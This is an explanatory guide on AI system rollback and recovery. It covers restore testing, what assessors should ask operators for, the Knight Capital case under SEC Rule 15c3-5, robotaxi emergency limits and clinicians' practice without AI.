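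The shop can easily correct the wrong system prompt by adding the prompt to the restore script. The false notes are more serious because they suggest that the shop's records of where memories came from are incomplete. The shop should not rely on selective repair until it finds out how those three notes got through.

Even with no double refunds in 100 crashes, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, so the shop should automate this test and run it 1,000 times.

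### What an assessor should ask to see

Knight's history shows why an assessor, such as an auditor, insurer or large customer, needs more than a list of safeguards. Knight's compliance staff had listed its controls and confirmed that they functioned, but had not considered what would happen if the router went wrong. Its chief executive then signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market-access rule. The SEC objected that this did not certify that the controls complied. Similarly, an operator may have a rollback procedure that doesn't work.

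It is best to watch a restore, or at least to read the record of the latest drill, including whatever failed and how the operator repaired it. The other evidence depends on the system:

| System | Evidence to ask for | Answer that suggests only the weights will go back |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | The list of parts for an older version, and a restore from it | "We keep every weight file" |
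| Hosted model | Its shutdown date, the saved prompts and settings, and tests of a replacement | "We just change the model name back" |
| Online learner | The oldest clean checkpoint, the event log and the result of a replay | "We can reload last night's model on the serving machines" |
| Assistant with memories or a search index | The sources of stored notes, the list of deletion requests, and a test of the old model with the current data | "The database is separate, so rollback doesn't affect it" |
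| Agent | A log of payments and messages outside the checkpoint, and the result of a crash during a payment | "It carries on from its last checkpoint" |

The assessor of a safe mode should ask how much traffic it handled in its last test, how that compares with the busiest hour of the past year, and how well staff perform without the AI.

For every type of system, it is useful to ask what a rollback would leave unchanged. A good answer lists specific databases, caches, unfinished tasks and payments. An operator who answers "nothing" has probably thought only about the model, because a rollback can't undo effects outside it, such as emails already sent.

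### Legal duties and advice

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which is legally binding on American brokers with direct access to the market. The rule requires each broker to have controls designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The broker must describe the controls in writing and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

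This is a general duty to manage risk, but the SEC applied it to the details of a failed recovery. It found that Knight lacked adequate controls for installing new code, preventing old code from starting again, and guiding staff during an incident. It also said that having a second person check the installation could have averted the loss. The duty is to have controls reasonably designed for the broker's risks, so another broker might meet it with different controls.

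A recent California law lets emergency services tell robotaxis to keep out of an area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Bilal Mahmood, the San Francisco supervisor who called the March hearing, said the law sets a 30-second limit, and contrasted this with the roughly 50 minutes that city staff had spent on hold. An operator under such a law already has one of its pass limits, and should test whether it can meet that limit on its busiest day.

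The proposals for practice without AI and for separate audits of doctors are professional advice. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospital training to cover the EU AI Act's duties on AI literacy, but a doctor can understand how an AI system works and still be out of practice at working without it. A hospital that relies on its doctors as a fallback therefore has good reason to follow the advice on practice too.
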